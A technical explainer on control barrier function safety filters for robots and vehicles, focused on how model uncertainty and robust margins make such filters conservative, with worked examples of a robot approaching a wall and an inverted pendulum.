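# Conservatism of control barrier function safety filters under model uncertainty

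## How a control barrier function filter works

A control barrier function filter is software that keeps a robot, vehicle or other machine within a set of states its designer considers safe. It checks each command from another controller against a mathematical model of the machine and passes the command on unchanged if it meets a safety condition. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that does. Engineers have applied the method to adaptive cruise control, lane keeping, walking robots, drones and teams of mobile robots. Part of its appeal is that it works with almost any controller, from simple hand-written code to a neural network that nobody can verify.

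The guarantee is proved for the model, and no model matches its machine exactly. To keep the guarantee when the model is wrong, the designer adds a margin, which makes the filter intervene earlier and more forcefully than the real machine may need. A mobile robot then stays further from walls or drives more slowly than it has to, or stops short of a doorway it could have passed through. Control engineers call this loss "conservatism".

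### Where the filter sits

In *Safety-critical control for autonomous systems*, Cohen, Molnar and Ames (2024) describe the software of a modern robot as a stack of modules for decision-making, planning and control, each of which may use a different model of the robot. At the top, a planner decides where the robot should go next. The planner may be a search over a map, or a language model that turns an instruction into subtasks. A nominal controller then converts the current goal into a command, such as a velocity or a wheel force. "Nominal" means only that the command has not been filtered yet. The command then goes through the safety filter before reaching the motors.

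On drones and robot arms, engineers commonly base the filter on a simple model in which the command is a velocity, and place a faster controller between the filter and the motors to track that velocity. This makes the filter much easier to design, but any lag or overshoot in the tracking becomes an error in the filter's model.

Control barrier functions are one of several ways to build a safety filter. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, divide a safety filter into a monitor that checks the proposed command, a fallback policy that can keep the robot safe, and a rule for intervening. Some filters leave the nominal controller alone until the state reaches the edge of the safe set, then switch entirely to the fallback. In principle this restricts the robot least, but if the nominal controller keeps pushing towards the edge, the filter switches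 back and forth and the robot moves jerkily. A barrier function filter instead corrects the command gradually, starting some distance before the edge. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, call the set of states in which a filter leaves the nominal command unchanged the filter-inactive set. The larger this set is, the less often the filter intervenes.

### The safe set and its boundary

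The filter needs a model of how the machine moves, and the standard one is control-affine:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here x is the state, a list of numbers such as position, heading and speed, and ẋ is its rate of change. The command is u. The term f(x) is the rate of change when u is zero, and g(x) sets how strongly and in which direction each component of the command acts. "Affine" means that u is only multiplied by g(x) and added to f(x), never squared or inside a sine. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada, 2014) models a car this way, with the force at the wheels as the command. Rolling resistance and air drag go into f, and g is one divided by the car's mass.

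The designer defines the safe set as all states x with h(x) ≥ 0, where h, the barrier function, is positive inside the set and zero on its boundary. A controller keeps the machine safe if every trajectory that starts in this set stays in it, a property called forward invariance.

Checking forward invariance directly would mean following every possible trajectory. The Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo found a way round this in 1942, in a nine-page note on differential equations that Menner and Lavretsky (2024), in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*, put into English. Nagumo's original condition concerns points of a closed set: from each one, the direction of motion must lead, to within any tolerance, towards other points of the set. For a set described by a smooth h, the modern version is shorter. The set is forward invariant if and only if

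ḣ(x) ≥ 0 at every x where h(x) = 0,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes as the machine moves. A trajectory can leave only by crossing the boundary, and at the boundary h is never falling.

The theorem's one technical condition is that the gradient of h must not vanish on the boundary. For example, suppose the safe set is all x ≥ 0 and is described by h = x³. Then ḣ = 3x²ẋ, which is zero at x = 0 whatever the machine does, so the test succeeds there even if the machine is driving straight out of the set. Using h = x instead avoids the problem.

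### From the boundary to the barrier condition

Nagumo's theorem applies to a system whose controller is already fixed. When the command u can still be chosen, the corresponding requirement is that at each boundary point some available u makes ḣ ≥ 0. This condition is enough to decide whether a set can be made safe, but it gives little help in designing a controller because it doesn't constrain the command until the state reaches the boundary.

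Two lines of work extended the condition into the interior of the safe set. In the 2000s, researchers verifying systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching introduced barrier certificates, which are functions that never increase along a trajectory and whose sign separates the starting states from the unsafe ones. *Constructive Safety using Control Barrier Functions* (Wieland and Allgöwer, 2007) applied the idea to systems with a command u and introduced the name "control barrier function". The survey *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) reduces the 2007 condition to the requirement that, at each state, some u makes ḣ ≥ 0.

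Applied throughout the safe set, that is far too strict. If h is the distance to a wall, a robot obeying ḣ ≥ 0 may never come any closer to the wall than it is now, even from the far side of the room. The 2014 cruise-control paper relaxed the requirement. It used a function B that grows to infinity at the boundary, and allowed B to increase at a rate of up to γ/B for some positive constant γ. With B = 1/h this works out as ḣ ≥ −γh³, so h may fall quickly when it is large and hardly at all when it is small. Functions that blow up at the boundary are awkward in embedded software, however, and have no meaning once the machine has strayed outside. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, therefore also developed a version that works with h itself, and it has become the standard one:

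ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

In this barrier condition, the gain α is any continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, and α(h) is most often a constant multiple of h. A function h is a control barrier function if, at every state, at least one available command satisfies the condition.

This suffices because h is zero on the boundary, so α(h) is also zero, the condition becomes ḣ ≥ 0, and Nagumo's theorem applies. The only other requirement is that the command vary smoothly enough with the state for the equations of motion to have a unique solution. With a linear gain α(h) = γh, the result follows without the theorem. The condition then prevents h from falling faster than it would under ḣ = −γh, whose solution, h(0)e^(−γt), never reaches zero if h(0) is positive.

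If a disturbance pushes the machine out of the safe set, the condition drives it back towards the set. Outside the set, h is negative, so −α(h) is positive and h must rise.

Requiring the barrier condition loses little generality. Ames and colleagues proved in 2016 that if the safe set is closed and bounded, and some controller makes it forward invariant, then an α exists for which that controller satisfies the condition. This can fail for unbounded sets, and they give a two-dimensional counterexample in which the set is invariant but h falls arbitrarily fast at points far out along it. Even when a suitable α exists, a poorly chosen α still rules out harmless commands.

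### Finding the nearest permitted command

By the chain rule, the rate of change of h splits into a part that does not depend on the command and a part proportional to it:

ḣ = ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u

Control theorists write the two coefficients as L_f h and L_g h. At any given moment the state is fixed, so both are plain numbers or vectors, and the barrier condition is a linear inequality in u. It cuts the space of commands in two with a flat plane and permits everything on one side. The filter then solves

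minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to L_f h + L_g h·u ≥ −α(h)

where u_nom is the nominal command. A squared distance minimised under linear constraints is a quadratic program, one of the easiest kinds of optimisation problem. Controllers of this form have run at 200 to 1,000 cycles a second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale-model cars.

With a single constraint and no limits on the command, the program needs no solver at all. The nearest point on the permitted side of a plane is either the point itself or its perpendicular projection onto the plane. Alan, Molnar and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Robust Control Barrier Functions From a Controller Design Perspective*, write the answer in the form

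u = u_nom + max{0, η}·(L_g h)ᵀ, with η = −(L_f h + L_g h·u_nom + α(h)) / ‖L_g h‖²

The bracketed term in η is the amount by which the nominal command satisfies the condition. If it is positive, η is negative, so the maximum is zero and the filter leaves the command unchanged. If it is negative, the filter moves the command in the direction that raises h fastest, stopping at the plane where the condition holds with equality.

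Motor limits enter the program as further linear constraints, and each obstacle adds its own barrier constraint. The simple formula then no longer applies in general. More seriously, the constraints may conflict, so that no available command satisfies them all. The program is then infeasible, and the theorem does not guarantee safety.

### A robot and a wall

In a simple one-dimensional example, a robot drives straight towards a wall. Its command u is its velocity in metres per second, positive towards the wall. The barrier function h is the distance to the wall in metres, and the gain is α(h) = 2h. The nominal controller always commands 1 m/s.

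Since the distance shrinks at the speed of the robot, ḣ = −u. In the notation above, L_f h = 0 and L_g h = −1. The barrier condition reads −u ≥ −2h, or

u ≤ 2h

The filter limits the robot's speed towards the wall to 2h metres per second, where h is the remaining distance in metres. Two metres from the wall the limit is 4 m/s, so the command of 1 m/s passes unchanged. The filter first intervenes at half a metre, where the limit falls to 1 m/s. From there the robot moves at the limit, which is 0.5 m/s at 25 cm and 0.2 m/s at 10 cm. Its distance follows h(t) = 0.5e^(−2t), which leaves about 7 cm after one second and 9 mm after two, and it never touches the wall. The filter never alters a command to back away, because such a command is always below the limit.

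The closed form gives the same result. With u_nom = 1, η equals 1 − 2h, so inside the last half-metre the filtered command is 1 − (1 − 2h) = 2h.

A digital filter recomputes its command at intervals and holds it in between, which the continuous-time theorem does not account for. In this example, the hold is harmless as long as the filter runs more than twice a second, because holding u = 2h for T seconds multiplies the distance by 1 − 2T, which then stays positive. For fast machines with stiff gains, the update rate must be chosen more carefully.

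### When the command acts on acceleration

The wall example works because the command is a velocity and appears directly in ḣ. If the command is a braking force, ḣ is still minus the speed, but the speed is now part of the state, and the force cannot change it instantly. The command first appears in the second derivative of h. The relative degree of h is the number of times one must differentiate it before the command appears, which is one for the velocity-controlled robot and two for the braking car. At relative degree two, L_g h is zero, and the barrier condition permits either every command or none. Distance to an obstacle is then not a valid barrier function, as Cohen and colleagues point out, even though it describes the obstacle accurately. Derajić (2026) gives the physical reason in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*: a robot may still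 have room in front of it and already be unable to avoid the collision. At 1 m/s, with brakes that manage 2 m/s², stopping takes 25 cm, so a robot 20 cm from the wall cannot stop in time even though h is positive.

One remedy is to include the speed in h. The 2014 cruise-control example used the rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be at least half the speedometer reading in km/h, a headway of 1.8 seconds. With h = D − 1.8v, where D is the gap and v the speed in metres per second, the wheel force appears in ḣ, so the filter can constrain it. The other common remedy keeps h unchanged and constrains its second derivative, ḧ ≥ −a₁h − a₂ḣ, with constants chosen so that h decays without overshooting zero. Ames and colleagues describe this in their 2019 survey for a walking robot that must place its feet on stepping stones.

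Neither remedy removes the limits of the brakes. Under the headway rule, h is zero for a car travelling at 100 km/h, 50 m behind a stationary car, and keeping h from falling would take a deceleration of about 15 m/s², or 1.5 g. For this reason, Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada, who considered a comfort limit of 0.3 g, used the force limits to construct a second barrier function. A machine can satisfy the original requirement in a state from which it cannot keep satisfying it, so the filter's safe set must contain only states from which it can.

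### Where model error enters

Everything so far has taken f and g to be exact. Alan, Molnar and colleagues (2023), in *Parameterized Barrier Functions to Guarantee Safety under Uncertainty*, write the true machine as the model plus two unknown terms:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u + f̃(x) + g̃(x)u

The filter can compute only the part of ḣ that comes from f and g, and it keeps that part at or above −α(h). The true rate of change therefore satisfies only

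ḣ ≥ −α(h) + ∇h·f̃ + ∇h·g̃u

When the last two terms are negative together, the barrier condition can fail. If it fails on the boundary, Nagumo's condition can fail too.

The term f̃ is an additive error, such as wind, a slope or a current, that acts regardless of the command. Suppose the floor in the wall example carries the robot forward at 0.1 m/s, and the model omits this motion. Inside the last half-metre the filter still commands an approach speed of 2h, so the true rate is ḣ = −2h − 0.1. At h = 0 the filter commands a full stop, but the robot hits the wall at 0.1 m/s, about 1.2 seconds after the filter first intervened. If the wall were not solid, the robot would come to rest 5 cm beyond its surface, where the command to retreat balances the drift. The overshoot stays small because the barrier condition pulls the state back from outside the safe set. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016)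 studied this robustness for general perturbations of the model in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*. It limits the overshoot but does not prevent a collision when the boundary is a solid wall.

Some additive errors, such as a constant offset in a motor driver, enter through the input channel. They have the form g(x)d for an unknown d and act like an extra command. These errors are milder in that the motors could cancel them exactly if d were known. They also affect h only where the command does, through L_g h, so a designer can bound their effect more tightly than that of errors in arbitrary directions.

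The term g̃u is an error proportional to the command, as when a worn motor delivers less than the controller orders or a heavier load weakens its response. Its effect therefore depends on the command at the time. If the wall robot's motors deliver 20 per cent too much speed, then ḣ = −2.4h near the wall. This violates ḣ ≥ −2h throughout the last half-metre, yet the robot never touches the wall, because the command shrinks to zero there. Proportional errors are dangerous where the filter has to use the motors to hold the machine back, as when a conveyor belt carries the robot towards the wall at 0.3 m/s. If the model includes the belt, the filter correctly commands 0.3 m/s in reverse at the wall, but motors that deliver 80 per cent of the order produce only 0.24 m/s, and the robot hits the wall at 0.06 m/s.

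Errors in the state estimate differ from model errors because they make the filter evaluate even a perfect model at the wrong point. If a range sensor reads 5 cm too long, the filter allows a speed of 2(h + 0.05), or 2h + 0.1. Near the wall, this is the same excess speed that the moving floor produced, and it causes the same collision. In more complicated machines, a wrong state estimate corrupts f, g, the gradient of h and α(h) at once, and their errors may not add up so simply.

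The usual protection against all of these is a robust margin σ. The designer makes σ large enough to cover the worst effect the error could have on ḣ and subtracts σ from the left-hand side of the filter's constraint.

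## What it means for a filter to be too conservative

Engineers use "conservatism" for four different losses. The safe set may be smaller than necessary. Inside the safe set, the filter may intervene earlier or more strongly than safety requires. The constraints may be infeasible at some states, leaving no permitted command. The robot may take longer over its task, travel further or fail to finish.

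One cause, such as an oversized margin, often produces several of these losses together. For this reason, *A Comprehensive Review on Control Barrier Functions* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) treats conservatism and infeasibility as coupled problems. But the losses are distinct, and fixing one may leave the others unchanged.

### Four losses, one at a time

The earlier robot driving towards a wall, with its speed limit of 2h, is enough to separate them.

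Suppose a cautious designer moves the boundary of the safe set 30 cm out from the wall. The robot can no longer use the last 30 cm, although with an exact model it could do so safely. At one metre from the wall, the speed limit is now 1.4 m/s. If the robot drives at 1 m/s and never has to come closer than a metre, the filter never intervenes and the task takes as long as before, even though the safe set is smaller.

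With the boundary back at the wall, the safe set is as large as possible. But lowering the gain from 2 to 0.5 makes the filter start slowing a robot approaching at 1 m/s when it is two metres from the wall, instead of half a metre. A trip that starts four metres from the wall and ends at one metre then takes 3.4 seconds instead of 3. On a production line where a new part arrives every five seconds, this delay doesn't reduce output.

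*Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, which works backwards from the dangerous states to find every state from which the system can still avoid them. The analysis gives each state a value, the smallest safety margin that the best controller can guarantee from there on. The states with non-negative values form the largest possible safe set. Yet the controller that comes with the analysis never lets the value fall, so a robot in the middle of a room may not move any closer to the wall. The filter is too restrictive to be useful, even though its safe set is as large as possible. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) adjusts the filter's restrictiveness separately from the safe set. Its method keeps the exact geometry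 of the constraints and uses a single parameter to set how the state approaches the boundary.

An overly conservative filter can also make the quadratic program infeasible. Suppose the floor carries the robot towards the wall at up to 0.1 m/s, but the designer allows for 0.3 m/s, so the speed limit becomes 2h − 0.3. If the motor can reverse at no more than 0.2 m/s, then within 5 cm of the wall the robot would have to retreat faster than the motor allows. The quadratic program has no solution there, even though reversing at 0.1 m/s would hold the robot in place. A robot switched on 2 cm from the wall would therefore get no command. A robot that drives at 0.5 m/s and stays half a metre away is unaffected, because the limit there is 0.7 m/s.

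A higher gain narrows this strip but cannot remove it, because α(h) is zero at the wall at any gain. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions for identifying such obstructions, which do not depend on the gain, when the model is linear.

In practice, engineers rarely let the program fail. They add a slack variable, which lets the command violate the barrier condition but penalizes the violation. The program then always has a solution, but, as Derajić points out, the safety guarantee holds only while the slack is zero. An oversized margin can therefore make the robot less safe. Nonzero slack also does not prove that the original constraints were infeasible, because a quadratic penalty generally leaves a little slack when the barrier condition is active, even if some command satisfies every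 constraint.

Task performance can suffer even when none of these faults is present. Suppose the robot can also move sideways and its goal is behind the wall, with a door two metres to the left. The nominal controller drives the robot straight towards the goal, and the filter stops it at the wall, where it stays. Every intervention is necessary, and the robot fails to reach the goal because it has no planner that accounts for the door.

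*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh et al., 2025) formally defines a perfect filter as one that changes a command only when that command could take the state out of the largest set in which the system can stay safe. It proves that, in the long run, the reward of a policy trained with a perfect filter approaches that of the best policy that never violates safety. The paper also describes experiments in which a simulated car was trained on two tasks with a filter that approved a command only if a simulated rollout from it ended in a safe stop. Across five random seeds, the car never violated a safety constraint and earned at least as much reward as a car trained without the filter.

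A policy that was not trained with the filter may instead keep proposing unsafe commands and oscillate as the filter overrides them. Task performance therefore depends partly on how well the controller and the filter work together. The theorem is less reassuring for ordinary barrier function filters, which usually guarantee safety for a smaller set of states than a perfect filter does.

### The loss that uncertainty forces

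Some of the space is lost because the machine isn't known exactly, and any method that guards against the worst case will lose it. The rest is lost because of the particular method used. Separating the two requires knowing how much space the best possible filter would lose under the same uncertainty.

*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines the largest robust invariant set as all states from which some control policy can keep the system safe forever, against every disturbance within the assumed bounds. Others call it the viability kernel, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes it as the largest achievable safe set. From any state outside it, every controller fails under some allowed disturbance. A filter with a worst-case guarantee can therefore cover all of this set but nothing outside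 it.

For example, a robot travelling at speed v with a deceleration of b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At 2 m/s, with brakes that deliver 4 m/s², that is 0.5 m. If the brakes may be worn and deliver only 2 m/s², the robot could need 1.0 m. If a filter let it get within 0.9 m of a wall at full speed and the brakes were at their worst, the robot would hit the wall at about 0.6 m/s, and no controller could prevent it. From 1.0 m, full braking is enough whatever the state of the brakes. The extra 0.5 m is therefore unavoidable, but a filter that keeps 1.6 m leaves 0.6 m more than the robot needs.

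The same loss can also be measured as a reduction in allowed speed. One metre from the wall, a robot with brakes known to be good may travel at up to 2.8 m/s, and one with possibly worn brakes at up to 2 m/s. If the cautious filter uses a stopping distance proportional to the square of the speed, it allows about 1.6 m/s.

Comparing the filter with an oracle filter, which knows the true model, gives a different figure. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vanishing Conservativeness Under Persistency of Excitation* (Gutierrez and Hoagg, 2024) judges conservatism this way, by the gap between the constraint in use and the constraint with known parameters. If the brakes are good, the oracle keeps 0.5 m, and the cautious filter appears to waste 1.1 m. That 1.1 m includes 0.5 m that no worst-case method could avoid, as well as the 0.6 m that a better one could recover.

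The measure of conservatism also depends on the assumed uncertainty bound. If the designer assumes that the brakes might deliver only 1.25 m/s², 1.6 m is exactly right. No filter could do better under that assumption, so the whole 0.6 m comes from the assumption. The designer can recover it only by finding a tighter bound, not by improving the algorithm. Zhao and colleagues attribute much of the conservatism of early robust filters to loose disturbance bounds.

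With a large enough bound, the largest robust invariant set may be empty. If the floor in the earlier example really could move at 0.3 m/s, a robot that can reverse at only 0.2 m/s could eventually hit the wall from anywhere in the room. No filter can guarantee safety in that case, so it would be wrong to call the filter too conservative.

Even the unavoidable loss depends on how the analysis models the disturbance. Reachability analysis usually treats the disturbance as an opponent that can react to the controller's current command but cannot foresee later ones. *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (2023) notes that such an opponent can push the state just across the boundary of a closed set. Its definition of robust invariance therefore requires the controller to keep the state within any chosen distance of the set, however small, for any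 chosen length of time. Real wind does not respond to a robot's commands, and worn brakes have a fixed strength that the robot could learn by testing them. A guarantee against the opponent also covers these milder cases, but it may restrict the robot more than they require.

Margin-based filters typically add conservatism of their own. Oh and colleagues (2026) trace it to the way σ enters the constraint. The designer replaces the worst effect of the uncertainty with an upper bound on it, so the resulting safe set is often strictly smaller than the largest robust invariant set. Other methods compute larger sets but need more computation.

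### Is the filter "minimally invasive"?

Control engineers often describe barrier function filters as minimally invasive. Derajić uses the phrase to mean that the nominal command passes through unchanged whenever it already satisfies the barrier constraint. Gutierrez and Hoagg call the underlying optimisation the minimum-intervention problem. Both descriptions are accurate but narrower than they sound, because the filter minimises only the change to the present command, given h, α and σ.

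Two filters that differ only in their gain are both "minimally invasive", but the one with the lower gain slows the wall robot much earlier. The nearest permitted command also depends on how one measures distance between commands. If a car's command combines steering and braking, the relative weight of the two can determine whether the filter makes the car swerve or brake.

The restriction to the present command matters more. A filter that waits until a correction is necessary may then need a large one, or a long series of them. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, measured the effect on a simulated drone flying past two spherical obstacles to a goal 14 m away. They defined total intervention as the sum, over 90 time steps, of the squared difference between the nominal acceleration and the one applied. They then compared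 an ordinary barrier function filter with two alternatives. A predictive filter planned 15 steps ahead, and another used a neural network to estimate how much intervention would still be needed later. All of them had the same exact model, the same motor limits and the same barrier constraints. For one representative start, the results were:

| Filter | Total intervention | Largest intervention in one step | Closest approach |
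|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function filter | 218.0 | 14.0 | 6.2 cm |
| Filter with learned future cost | 93.6 | 10.6 | 21.7 cm |
| Predictive filter | 85.5 | 6.2 | 22.2 cm |

The best trajectory that Autenrieb and colleagues found offline had a total of 74.4, about a third of the ordinary filter's. At the first time step, the ordinary filter did not change the nominal command because it was permitted. The learned filter changed it slightly, which avoided much larger corrections later. Over 100 starts, the average totals were 200.5 for the ordinary filter, 101.3 for the learned one and 83.8 for the predictive one. The filters with lower totals needed more computing time per step, with the learned filter taking 3.31 milliseconds and the predictive filter 24.97, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary filter.

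Some of the gap arises because the measure squares each correction. A single correction of 1 m/s² counts as 1, while four corrections of 0.25 m/s² count as 0.25 in total, so spreading a correction out lowers the total. Still, more than half of the ordinary filter's intervention was avoidable, even though the experiment contained no model error and left the safe set unchanged.

A filter that waits until the last moment to intervene can perform worse than one that acts earlier. Oh and colleagues (2026) tested a "least-restrictive" filter, which switches to a fallback policy at the last moment, on a simulated four-legged robot while a learned adversary disturbed it. The switching filter changed the commands considerably more than a barrier-type filter did and often kept the robot from making real progress. It kept the robot safe in only 38 per cent of 50 trials, against 100 per cent for the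 barrier-type filter. Both filters relied on learned approximations, so learning errors may explain part of the difference, and an exact switching filter would not have failed in this way.

### What the common measures miss

Set volume, as a share of the largest robust invariant set, is the most direct measure of lost space. It doesn't depend on the task, which is useful when one filter serves many tasks. But it gives a corner the robot never visits the same weight as a doorway it needs. It also ranks sets poorly when neither contains the other. *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022) reports a case in which one method's safe set includes states that two others leave out but does not, in general, contain every state in one of those two. The paper reports the largest control intervention alongside set size. For complex machines, volume may not be available, since grid-based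 reachability solvers rarely handle more than five or six state variables and the simulated four-legged robot has 36.

The intervention rate, the share of time steps at which the filter changes the command, is easy to record on any robot. However, it counts a slight correction and an emergency stop equally, and an unsafe nominal controller raises it even when the filter is perfect. A fairer measure would count only needless interventions, those where the nominal command was already in the largest set of safe commands at that state. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) characterises this set.

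When the set can't be computed, sampling can be used instead. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) calls a filter ε-restrictive if it overrides a command only when a randomly drawn continuation would be safe with probability at most ε. The smaller ε is, the fewer needless interventions the filter can make. But the probability depends on which continuations the sampler tends to draw, so a filter with a small ε can still miss a safe continuation that is rarely sampled. ε also doesn't measure how far the filter moved the command.

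A robot's closest approach to an obstacle can be a misleading measure of conservatism. A robot that stays far away may be wasting space, but in the drone test the filters that intervened least kept more than three times as much distance as the ordinary one. The distance also depends partly on luck. If the braking robot correctly starts its stop at 1.0 m and its brakes turn out to be good, it stops half a metre from the wall, but the filter could not safely have used that space. Only runs in which the disturbance is at its worst can show how much of the distance was unnecessary.

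The robot's owner cares about completion time and task success, but both depend on the nominal controller as much as on the filter. Averaging time over completed runs can make a filter look better than it is if it stops the robot from completing the hard ones. Success rates can be too coarse to distinguish filters. In the drone test, the drone reached the goal from all 100 starts with every filter, though the filters' average total interventions differed by a factor of more than two. All of these measures also need to be reported with a safety rate. With no filter, the four-legged robot had an intervention rate of zero but stayed safe in only 16 per cent of its trials.

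## Worst-case margins and the space they take away

The robust margin σ has to cover e = ∇h·f̃ + ∇h·g̃u, the part of ḣ that the filter cannot compute. The designer does not know e but may know how negative it can get. If e never falls below −σ, the filter can enforce

L_f h + L_g h·u − σ ≥ −α(h)

in place of the ordinary barrier condition. The true ḣ is then at least −α(h) + σ + e, which is at least −α(h), so the guarantee carries over from the model to the machine. In 2023, Alan and colleagues put eleven published methods into this common form. The methods differ in their formula for σ.

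The filter now rejects every command that satisfies the ordinary condition by less than the margin σ, even when there is no error. By Nagumo's theorem, σ only has to cover the error e on the boundary of the safe set, so a designer can reduce the margin deeper inside the set.

### Formulas for the margin

Suppose the designer knows only that the additive error f̃ never exceeds a length p, and that the machine responds to commands exactly as modelled. The worst error points straight down the gradient of h and lowers ḣ by p‖∇h‖, which gives

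σ = p‖∇h‖

Alan and colleagues trace this form to a 2018 paper by Jankovic. The designer has to supply only one number, but the form guards against errors in every direction, including some that are physically impossible.

Their inverted pendulum example shows how conservative this can be. A 2 kg mass sits on top of a light 1 m rod, a motor at the pivot applies a torque, and an unknown horizontal force of up to 2 N pushes the mass. The state is the angle and angular velocity, and the safe set is an ellipse around the upright position. When the pendulum is at rest on the edge of the ellipse, 0.25 radians (14°) from upright, the published parameters give a margin of 8.2, but the force can lower ḣ by only about 1.9. The rest of the margin covers an error in the rate of change of the angle, which cannot occur because that rate is the angular velocity by definition.

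The unknown force acts on the pendulum like an extra motor torque, so it enters through the input channel as g(x)d. If the length of d is at most d̄, a margin of

σ = d̄‖L_g h‖

is enough. In the same state it comes to 2.0, a quarter of the general margin. A later paper by Alan and colleagues (2025) recommends fitting σ to the safe set and the type of error for this reason, since a larger σ shrinks the set of permitted commands.

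When the error is proportional to the command, the margin depends on the command that the filter is still choosing. Buch, Liao and Seiler (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Sector-Bounded Uncertainties*, consider an actuator whose output lies within a known range, such as 80 to 120 per cent of the command. They centre the model on the middle of the range and write θ for the largest relative error, here 0.2. The worst error has length θ‖u‖ and points in the direction that lowers h fastest, so

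σ = θ‖L_g h‖‖u‖

The length ‖u‖ is the square root of a sum of squares, so if u has several components, the constraint is no longer linear and the boundary of the permitted commands is curved. The filter becomes a second-order cone program, in which each constraint keeps the length of some vector below a linear expression. Such programs are convex and have reliable solvers, but they generally take more computation than a quadratic program. If the command is a single number, or each motor has its own independent error, Buch and colleagues recover a quadratic program by splitting every component of u into a positive and a negative part.

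The designer often knows the equations of motion but not some of their parameters, such as a mass or a friction coefficient. Cohen, Belta and Tron (2022), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Control Systems with Uncertainty*, assume that each unknown parameter lies in a known interval, so the possible values form a box. Because ḣ is linear in the parameters, its worst value occurs at a corner of the box. A box for n parameters has 2ⁿ corners, so writing one constraint per corner soon becomes impractical. Linear programming duality lets the filter work with the box's 2n faces instead. This adds auxiliary variables that identify the worst corner, and the filter remains a quadratic program even when the unknown parameters multiply the command.

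A designer can also skip the equations of motion and bound the error in the barrier function's rate of change directly. Nguyen and Sreenath (2020), in *Robust Safety-Critical Control for Dynamic Robotics*, do this with one bound for a constant error and another for a relative error. They simulated a two-legged robot carrying an unknown load over stepping stones. The method is simple to implement, but they offer no principled way to choose the bounds.

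### What a wrong bound costs

In the wall example, suppose the floor may carry the robot towards the wall at up to 0.2 m/s. The gradient of h has length 1, so σ is 0.2, and the speed limit of 2h becomes

u ≤ 2h − 0.2

The filter now starts to slow a robot approaching at 1 m/s when it is 0.6 m from the wall instead of 0.5 m. If the floor turns out not to move, the speed limit reaches zero at 0.1 m, so the robot stops there and can never use the last 10 cm. If someone switches it on 2 cm from the wall, the filter makes it back away.

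If the floor moves at a steady speed p, the robot comes to rest where 2h − p̂ + p = 0, so h = (p̂ − p)/2. The table gives h for several assumed bounds and actual floor speeds.

| Assumed bound p̂ | Filter intervenes at | Still floor | Floor at 0.1 m/s | Floor at 0.2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 cm | stops at the wall | hits the wall | hits the wall |
| 0.1 m/s | 55 cm | stops 5 cm short | stops at the wall | hits the wall |
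| 0.2 m/s | 60 cm | stops 10 cm short | stops 5 cm short | stops at the wall |

Alan and colleagues proved a general version of this calculation in 2023. Suppose the true error has length at most p, and the filter uses σ = p̂‖∇h‖. At a state where h equals some number h*, the filter guarantees

ḣ ≥ −α(h*) + ‖∇h‖(p̂ − p)

If the right-hand side is not negative at any such state, Nagumo's theorem applies to the set h ≥ h* just as it did to the original safe set. A system that starts in that set therefore stays in it. The best h* comes from

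α(h*) = δ(p̂ − p)

where δ is a bound on the length of the gradient at the states with h = h*. For the guarantee to hold, δ must be a lower bound if p̂ is too large and an upper bound if p̂ is too small. Alan and colleagues call h − h* a parameterized barrier function. When p̂ exceeds p, h* is positive and the system keeps to a smaller set than the designer intended. When p̂ falls short, h* is negative and the system may leave the safe set, but only by a known amount.

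In a test of the result on the pendulum, a force pushed at the full 2 N in one direction for five seconds, reversed for five, stopped for five and then returned. The pendulum stayed in the safe set with the exact bound but left it with half the bound. With double the bound, it stayed safe but kept to a smaller region.

For the pendulum, h is 1 at the upright position and 0 at the edge of the safe set. With the published parameters, the formula gives an h* of about 0.34 when the bound is doubled, which confines the pendulum to an ellipse with two-thirds of the safe set's area. When the bound is halved, h* is about −0.67, so the pendulum is only guaranteed to stay within an ellipse whose area is two-thirds larger than the safe set's. The simulated trajectories stayed within both limits.

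Buch and colleagues saw the same growth in caution with proportional errors. They simulated a car travelling at 28 m/s towards an obstacle with a 3 m exclusion zone. With the worst steering error for θ = 0.5, an ordinary barrier function filter let the car cut slightly into the zone, while the robust filter kept it out. They then removed the steering error and raised the θ assumed in the design from 0.2 to 0.8. The car took an increasingly cautious path around the obstacle.

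Designers cannot always see this loss from a safety guarantee. Input-to-state safety, a widely used alternative, replaces the error bound with a tuning constant ε and sets σ = ‖∇h‖²/ε. Its standard theorem guarantees that the state stays in a set somewhat larger than the safe set. In two pendulum simulations with this margin, the state never left the original safe set, though a designer who read only the theorem might have concluded that the margin was too small. The parameterized barrier function gave a much closer estimate of where the state stayed than the theorem did.

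### When no command satisfies the constraint

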